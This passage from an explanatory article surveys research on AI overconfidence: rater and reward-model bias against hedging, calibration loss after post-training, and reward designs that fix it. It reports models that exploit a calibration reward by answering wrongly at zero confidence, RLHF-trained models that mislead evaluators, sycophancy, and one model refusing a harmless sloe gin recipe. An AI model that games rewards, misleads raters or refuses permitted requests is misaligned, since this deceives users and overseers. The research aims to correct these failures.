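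The gap in the preference data was only 8%, so evaluators may have penalised doubt less than accuracy alone would justify. The comparison is rough because evaluators can't always tell which answer is right, and because the datasets contain summaries and conversations as well as factual answers. In a conversation, "maybe" may just soften a suggestion. But the calculation shows that a preference for unhedged texts isn't enough to prove a bias against hedging.

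Hedging could also accompany something else that evaluators dislike, such as disagreement. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that optimising AI systems for human preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. An answer that politely corrects the user may begin with a hedge such as "I'm not sure that's right", while an answer that agrees is less likely to need one. An evaluator who chooses the second answer because it agrees will then seem to dislike hedging.

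Lists of phrases also miss much of what makes a text sound confident. Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate the assertiveness of 800 texts, including newspaper comments, online arguments and scientific writing, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Its average squared error was less than half that of earlier measures. A measure like this could show whether evaluators in preference data favor assertive-sounding answers even when they contain no strengtheners, but not whether they chose those answers for their tone or their content.

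### Raters notice fewer errors in assertive answers

To separate tone from content, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively, "as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". For other texts, they gave no such instruction or varied the complexity of the language instead.

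One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, a second looked for particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Hosking and colleagues also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error, excluding those in which the model refused the request.

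| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the request: crowdworkers | Misstated the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers' rates are right, crowdworkers noticed roughly 57% of the factual errors in cautious answers, 21% in answers with no instruction and 9% in authoritative ones, although they had been asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

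The researchers' own rates are uncertain. If they spread their 300 checks evenly over the five styles, the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% amounts to only seven or eight answers. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

Crowdworkers may also have marked more errors in cautious answers because they disliked them, rather than because they took confidence as a sign of accuracy. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. This suggests that a bad overall impression of an answer can affect how people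 judge its facts. Either way, the ratings would overstate the accuracy of assertive answers.

Factual errors also affected people's ratings of overall quality much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such ratings would get only a weak signal that a confident answer was false.

Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. But raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers are usually more persuasive. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. Comparing answers written under different instructions provides more direct evidence. Answers written under an instruction to be authoritative had slightly higher average ratings than those written with no instruction, and answers written under an instruction to be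 cautious had the lowest.

The study also found that, at the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had gone through RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models also differ in size, developer and training data, among other things, and these could explain the difference. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores, so both models had learned from human judgments. Llama 2 was not always assertive, either. Its normal answer to a question about how to make sloe gin was a warning that doing so might be illegal, with no recipe.

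### Reward models and stated confidence

Researchers can test reward models more precisely than they can test people, because they can have a model score the same answer many times with different wording. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, trained on the four datasets they had searched. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities, each consisting only of an opening such as "I think it's", with no answer after it. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing uncertainty −1.86.

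These gaps are far larger than the evaluators' choices justify. If the scores work like those of Anthropic's early reward model, where a text with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being chosen, the gaps imply that evaluators would choose a plain opening over a weakener 99.7% of the time. A reward model that had learned only that evaluators choose texts with weakeners 47% of the time would score them about 0.1 points below the alternatives. The unfinished replies may explain much of the difference. Some of the weakeners, such as "I can't answer this question with certainty", also look like refusals when no answer follows.

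In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used complete answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers in which one is marked as better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached a random rating to each answer, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and from 7 to 10 for high.

When two copies of the same answer had different confidence ratings, the reward models generally scored the more confident copy higher, whether it was the better or the worse answer in the original pair. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without any ratings. The strength of the bias varied between models, and it was weaker without the instruction asking for a rating.

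A reward model should score a good answer higher when it states high confidence, so the results for the worse answers matter more. But the worse answer in a pair isn't necessarily wrong. In one example, a rejected answer gave reasonable instructions for cleaning a car and then stated a confidence of 2 out of 10. An evaluator could fairly prefer the same advice with a higher confidence rating.

Leng and colleagues also note that the data used to train reward models seldom contain confidence ratings. The models therefore had little chance to learn when "Confidence: 2" was appropriate. The models may have favoured high numbers because of a general association between confident language and good answers. The researchers then changed the training so that reward models would favour high confidence only on better answers.

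### The same answer with and without a hedge

The most direct evidence comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering maths, general knowledge and academic subjects. The study changed only the opening words of complete answers, so that each began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

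The researchers argue that a reward model capable of the task should score an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. The table shows how far the models fell short of this before and after the researchers corrected them. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four sets of questions. The last two show the drop, in percentage points, in how often a model picked the right answer over a wrong one when the right answer was hedged.

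| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above flat one: before | After | Accuracy lost when the right answer had a hedge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

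Before the correction, every model usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The Skywork model based on Llama led a major ranking of reward models at the time, but on maths questions it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one almost three quarters of the time.

This preference depended little on whether the model could identify the right answer. On a set of exam questions, the same Skywork model scored the flat version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and 98.6% when it had not. The Allen Institute's model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it favoured flat answers 85% of the time when its ranking was correct and 24% when it was wrong, much as a well-calibrated evaluator would.

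The lost accuracy is better evidence of the size of the penalty for hedging than the rates near 100%, because it shows that a few words of doubt often outweighed the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A small penalty could also produce rates near 100%, since a reward model that had learned that evaluators choose the unhedged version 53% of the time would still score that version higher in every pair.

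Length could also explain the penalty for hedging, since a hedge makes an answer longer and Fein and colleagues found that the four newer models penalised long answers. But in a separate maths test, making right answers almost three times as long lowered the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy by only 7.5 points. Adding a short hedge had lowered it by 27.1 points. The OpenAssistant model also penalised hedges, even though it strongly favoured long answers.

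Zhou and colleagues had tested the OpenAssistant model with unfinished replies. Its bias was much milder with complete answers, and was the mildest of the five models' on the accuracy measure. But it was also by far the worst at distinguishing good answers from bad ones, so random errors may have hidden some of its bias.

The bias was stronger in newer reward models, so it can't be blamed on old datasets. But the five models aren't independent cases, because the three Skywork models share a training method. Companies' private reward models may also differ from these public ones. And the single phrase "I'm not entirely sure" can't represent every way of expressing doubt. Gaertig and Simmons found that people rated advisors lower for saying "not sure" but accepted numerical probabilities, and reward models might also treat the two differently.

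### Removing the bias, and what can go wrong

Fein and colleagues corrected much of the bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers and computes a score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for hedged answers and for unhedged ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing hedging. Before the model scored a new answer, they removed the part of the answer's list that lay along that direction.

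After the correction, hedging the right answer barely reduced the models' accuracy on average. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The Llama-based Skywork model also became better at judging when a hedge was appropriate. On the exam questions, it now favoured the unhedged version of a right answer 65% of the time when its ranking was correct and 34% when it was wrong.

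Even after the correction, the models scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged one in only 46% to 70% of cases, whereas a perfect evaluator would do so every time. The correction removes a general penalty for hedging, but it doesn't enable a reward model to identify wrong answers.

Correcting a reward model's confidence bias can also remove useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured whether the models favoured higher confidence on questions they got right. Before correction, the correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Fully removing the directions associated with the confidence labels raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, whose response to confidence had apparently reflected real knowledge as well as bias. A partial correction left the second model's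 correlation almost unchanged.

The same approach didn't work for sycophancy. The researchers couldn't make reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones, or causing other problems.

### Chatbots as graders

Developers can also ask a chatbot to compare two answers or give one a mark, but the reward-model tests don't show how chatbots treat hedged answers when grading. Fein and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty responses expressed in cases where the original and corrected reward models picked different responses. It rated the corrected models' picks as expressing more uncertainty. This suggests that the correction works on ordinary responses and that a chatbot can recognise hedging, but GPT-5.1 wasn't judging which response was better.

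A chatbot used as a grader may have the same bias as a reward model if it learned from human preferences. But researchers can instruct it to score an honest "I'm not sure" above a confident mistake. Giving it an answer key would make the wording matter even less. Leng and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o the correct answers and asked only whether a model's response matched. Without an answer key, a grader may have to rely on how the answer sounds.

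Researchers could test this at little cost by having a chatbot grade the same answers with and without hedges, under several different instructions, and checking whether its marks changed. They would need to include wrong answers, because a grader can rightly prefer an unhedged correct answer to a hedged one.

### Changing only the wording for human evaluators

A similar experiment could test whether human evaluators are biased. Evaluators would compare pairs of answers to the same question, with wording and correctness varied independently. Each answer would have a version with a strengthener, one with a weakener and one that is a plain statement. Researchers could add neutral words to the plain version to keep length constant.

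The most informative pairs would be those in which confidence and accuracy conflict. An evaluator who wants honest answers should prefer a hedged answer, right or wrong, to a confident wrong one. If evaluators chose the confident wrong answer much more often than they did when both answers had equally confident wording, the difference in wording would be responsible.

Giving half the evaluators the correct answers would help explain the bias. If the calibration hypothesis is right, these informed evaluators should penalise confident mistakes, and developers could reduce the bias by giving raters more time and better ways to check facts. If informed evaluators still preferred confident mistakes, developers would have to change what they ask raters to reward.

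The experiment would need to be large to detect a bias as small as the one in the public datasets. If evaluators chose hedged answers 47% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without bias, researchers would need about 2,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could then train a reward model on the same comparisons and check its predictions against the evaluators' choices. If the model predicted that evaluators would choose the hedged answer only 20% of the time, most of the bias would have arisen in training the reward model, and better evaluators alone wouldn't remove it.

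## Training experiments on what makes AI systems overconfident

A bias in evaluators or reward models matters only if training passes it on to the AI system. Researchers test this by comparing a model's confidence before and after training, or by training copies of the same model with different rewards.

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, using example conversations, evaluators' preferences, or tasks with answers a computer can check.

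### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities it computed internally for options A to D with how often those options were right. The base model was well calibrated, but its calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the graphs of both results.

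Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If a model gives 90% to one of two possible answers, and that answer is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.76. Lowering the probability to 70% would cut the penalty to 0.61, so training pushes the model toward 70%.

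Reinforcement learning lacks this correction. If option A is right on 60% of questions of a certain kind and option B is right on the rest, a model trained only to maximise right answers does best by always choosing A, so its probability for A climbs towards 100%. Its internal probabilities can therefore become miscalibrated even if no evaluator prefers confident wording.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but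 right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 20 points.

The table averages their results over the six models. The chat format is the set of markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's own.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error, internal probabilities | Calibration error, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 39.3 points |
| Post-trained, without the chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 54.8 points |
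| Post-trained, with the chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 60.8 points |

Post-training made the models more accurate, but it worsened the calibration of both their internal probabilities and their stated percentages. Before post-training, the internal probabilities were nearly calibrated, but the stated percentages were already far too high.

The errors in the last column are larger than those a user would see, because the researchers made each model rate all four options separately and only one was correct. A model that said 85% for every option would have an error of 60 points. Internal probabilities can't all be high like this because they have to add up to 100% across the options. The two columns therefore don't contradict earlier work by Tian and colleagues, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite as finding that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their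 internal probabilities.

The models' confidence in an answer was also 18 percentage points higher, on average, when it appeared in their own chat message than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Moving the answer into the user's message cut the calibration error of the stated percentages by about the same amount. A developer could do this without retraining the model, but it would not eliminate the overconfidence.

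These comparisons treat post-training as one step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates two parts of it, using three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated. The third version, also trained on evaluators' preferences through direct preference optimization, was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training harms calibration more than imitation training does, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

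### Testing whether reward models pass on their bias

One possible cause of overconfidence is that evaluators favour confident answers and reward models learn to do the same. Leng and colleagues found this bias in reward models and also looked for its effects in training. They asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

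Higher ratings did not always mean worse calibration. Leng and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Its calibration error fell after ordinary RLHF in nine of the twelve comparisons, although they summarise the results as showing that ordinary RLHF harms calibration. Judging from the figures, Llama's average confidence on CommonsenseQA without reasoning rose by about one point, from roughly 93% to 94%, while its accuracy rose by almost five points. Mistral 7B's calibration error changed only slightly, rising in some comparisons and falling in others.

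In this ordinary RLHF training, the prompts did not ask for confidence ratings, so the reward model had little chance to reward high ones. A second version used the same reward model but asked for a rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. After this version, Llama's calibration error was higher than after ordinary RLHF in nine of the twelve comparisons. The results for Mistral were mixed.

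Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections. For the first, they took pairs of answers in which one was clearly better and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. They trained the reward model to score the high-confidence copy of the better answer above its low-confidence copy, and to do the reverse for the worse answer. Then they ran reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model.

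The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how its scores become rewards:

1. Remove the confidence rating and have the reward model score the rest of the answer.
2. Compare this score with a running average of recent scores.
3. Raise the reward if a better-than-average answer came with high confidence or a worse-than-average answer came with low confidence, and lower it if they did not match.

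With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule is

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model was 90% confident and 1.2 if it was 10% confident. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

The table shows the results for Llama on CommonsenseQA without step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives resolution on the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%.

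| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 59% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 58% |
| Prompts ask for confidence, reward model uncorrected | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 51% |
| Same prompts, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 56% |
| Corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 58% |

The third and fourth rows are the clearest test of the cause, because the two versions used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Correcting the bias cut the calibration error almost in half with little loss of accuracy. A biased reward model can therefore make an AI system overstate its confidence, at least when training includes requests for confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues also found that neither correction did much harm to general conversation skills.

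The corrected model's resolution was barely better than before RLHF, so the corrections mainly taught it to state lower confidence rather than to recognise its mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama answered about 10% of questions correctly when it did not reason first, and its calibration error was still 80 points after the second correction.

Neither correction gives the model a reason to state intermediate probabilities, either. Under the second, the adjustment grows in proportion to confidence, so a model whose expected score is above average gets the most reward by claiming 100%, even if its answer is only slightly more likely than not to be right. Neither method uses an answer key, which saves the work of making one, but a better-than-average answer to a hard question may still be wrong.

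### Why grading by correctness encourages guessing

Overconfidence could also arise without any bias towards confident wording. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep making things up because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

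If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining scores higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* expects to gain from answering only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

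They want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little influence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than an answer rated "fair" despite containing invented facts.

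This argument explains why models guess, but not why they claim to be sure of their guesses. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average whether it says "I'm 30% sure" or "I'm 90% sure". Under a squared penalty like the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57 for claiming 90% and 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 for claiming 30%. Right-or-wrong grading alone neither raises stated confidence nor corrects it.

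### What happens when only correctness counts

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested how training a model only for correctness affects the confidence it states. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For some questions, they removed the relevant paragraphs to give the model less information. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ran a similar experiment at the AI company Cohere with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on maths problems with numerical answers and tested them on maths and three other datasets.

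The table also includes two kinds of reward for calibrated confidence. The last column averages over the datasets the models were not trained on.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| | Correctness and squared penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |
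| Cohere 7B | Before training | 76.1% | 20.8 points | 47.2 points |
| | Correctness only | 78.9% | 21.1 points | 57.2 points |
| | Correctness and squared penalty | 78.6% | 9.2 points | 28.5 points |
| | CALIBER | 78.0% | 2.8 points | 15.7 points |
| Cohere 30B | Before training | 75.1% | 13.7 points | 47.8 points |
| | Correctness only | 83.3% | 16.2 points | 58.7 points |
| | Correctness and squared penalty | 82.6% | 2.9 points | 23.7 points |
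| | CALIBER | 81.7% | 2.2 points | 17.8 points |

In each of the correctness-only rows, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100%, so the models must have claimed near certainty on almost every answer. Their confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After training, a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one only 50% to 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 54% to 64% before.

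After training, the Qwen model's calibration improved on HotpotQA, the dataset it had practised on, and got worse on the others. Its stated confidence rose from roughly 93% to nearly 100% in both cases. On HotpotQA, its accuracy rose by 23 points, more than its confidence did. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened.

The reward in these experiments depended only on whether the final answer was right, so a model can become overconfident even without evaluators who prefer confident wording. It is less clear why this training raised stated confidence, since stated confidence didn't affect the reward. The increase may be a side effect of teaching a model to commit to one answer.

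### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues corrected the problem by adding the squared penalty to the reward. The model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and earns

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 if it says 30%, and 0.3 − 0.57 = −0.27 if it says 90%. More generally, an honest model with a chance *p* of being right expects a reward of *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer it thinks most likely.

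This reward reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 3 and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on maths problems, the error fell from 26 points to 10 and accuracy was almost unchanged. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. When the researchers gave the correctness-only model the same instructions to analyse its doubts, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points without this analysis.

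The reward that Damani and colleagues used is closely related to the test that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose the examiner draws the threshold *t* at random with density 2(1 − *t*), which makes low thresholds more likely than high ones, and counts the model's answer only if its stated confidence is above the threshold. The average score is then exactly the reward. A model that overstates its confidence will sometimes have an answer counted when the penalty for a mistake is too high to make answering worthwhile. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the link between the reward and the test.

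### When models can profit from wrong answers

A model rewarded only for calibration can avoid any squared penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. If it instead makes an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success and reports 30% confidence, its average penalty is 0.21. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with only the squared penalty, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

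Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive to give wrong answers with zero confidence only if the squared penalty isn't too large. If the penalty is doubled, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, so the model does better to give a wrong answer with zero confidence and score zero. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

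The training results partly matched this prediction. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, compared with correctness-only training. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. On the easier BigMath set, accuracy hardly changed, even though the model got only a third of BigMath's hard questions right. Models therefore don't always learn to exploit a loophole in the reward.

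Some of the answers counted as wrong under such rewards were admissions of ignorance, such as "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A user might welcome these on questions the model would probably get wrong. They are a problem when the model gives up on questions it could have answered, or when a developer wants its best guess and an honest probability.

Tan and colleagues also compared eight rewards that a model cannot increase by answering wrongly, and that differ in how heavily they punish overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Across three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families, training that rewarded only correctness generally left the models most overconfident, and rewards that punished overconfidence more heavily generally made them less overconfident. Most of these rewards reduced accuracy only slightly, but the one that punished overconfidence most heavily reduced it from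 53% to 33% on easy DeepMath questions.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, the method with the lowest calibration errors in the table of training results, trains a model to estimate its confidence twice. Before it starts reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. Training compares the first estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and the second with whether the answer was correct, then penalizes the square of each difference.

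If a model solves a problem in three of ten attempts, its first estimate should be 30% every time. Its second estimate should be lower on an attempt where it finds a contradiction in its reasoning, and higher on one where it can verify the result. In the experiments, the 7B model's confidence on the three other datasets rose by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 4 when it was wrong.

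Finlay and colleagues swapped which estimate training compares with which target to test whether the pairing matters. On familiar maths problems, the swapped version of the 7B model was slightly better calibrated. On the other three datasets, the original version was better calibrated at both model sizes.

The results on familiar problems are probably somewhat too favorable, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose the best version of each model and to report its performance. This problem affects every method they compared, but not the results on the other datasets, where CALIBER still did best on average.

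The experiments also show that a low calibration error can mislead. Another method, which asked the 30B model for its confidence only before reasoning, had an error of 2.3 points, almost as low as CALIBER's 2.2. But a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one only 51% of the time, compared with 80% under CALIBER. With this method the model was, like Ben, calibrated overall, but its ratings did not show a user which answers to doubt.

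Calibration remained poor on the least familiar questions. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the 30B model was right about 5% of the time. After CALIBER training its calibration error was still 40 points, which implies an average confidence of around 45%. The squared penalty that Damani and colleagues introduced greatly reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 30B model got 43% right with the penalty, 60% with correctness-only training and 58% with CALIBER.

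All of these experiments used questions that a computer or another model could check against a known answer, and models that stated their confidence as a number when asked. They don't show whether the training would also change how models word their answers in ordinary conversation, where users usually see plain statements without a number.

### Answers that evaluators fail to catch

Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing, because a model can earn more reward by persuading evaluators without improving its answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human evaluators had more trouble telling when a model's answers were wrong after ordinary RLHF, even though no one had instructed or trained the model to deceive.

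This is related to overconfidence but distinct from it. A wrong answer may become harder to catch because it cites more favourable evidence, has its mistake buried in a long chain of reasoning, or includes code that is hard to follow, even if its stated confidence is only 60%. An answer stated with certainty can also contain an error that any careful reader would spot. To find out how much of the effect came from confidence, researchers would have to vary the expressed certainty while keeping the content of the answers fixed.

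A reward model that no longer favours high confidence ratings could still reward a misleading argument. Grading against an answer key, where one exists, would deal with both problems, because a persuasive mistake would get no more reward than an obvious one. But developers rely on human approval mainly for tasks that have no answer key.

### How developers report calibration now

Moore's 2026 tests found that current models were still overconfident on average, but developers publish little about this. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. The 2023 GPT-4 report had included it, but later releases did not follow that example. Sanz-Guerrero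 and von der Wense call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

The training experiments used models of at most 30 billion parameters, and the detailed before-and-after comparison was limited to six models whose developers had released both versions. Public evidence therefore doesn't show whether companies have solved overconfidence in their largest models. They may use rewards like those of Damani and colleagues, or other methods they haven't described.

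Some benchmarks measure abstention, meaning how often a model declines to answer questions and whether it declines the right ones. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, where models struggled to abstain appropriately and often did worse after being trained to reason. But abstention is a coarser measure than calibration. A model could decline every question it had less than a 50% chance of getting right and answer the rest in the same tone. It would do well on a test with a 50% threshold, but users could not tell which answers were 55% likely to be right and which were 99% likely.

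Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want developers to publish a calibration score beside every benchmark result. This would take little extra work on multiple-choice, maths and coding tests, which already record whether each answer is right and would only need a confidence rating added. It is harder for essays and open-ended advice, because researchers have no agreed way to judge whether a whole response is correct. A published calibration score would let customers compare models. Kalai and colleagues instead propose changing the main score, so that developers trying to top the rankings would lose points when their models guess confidently.
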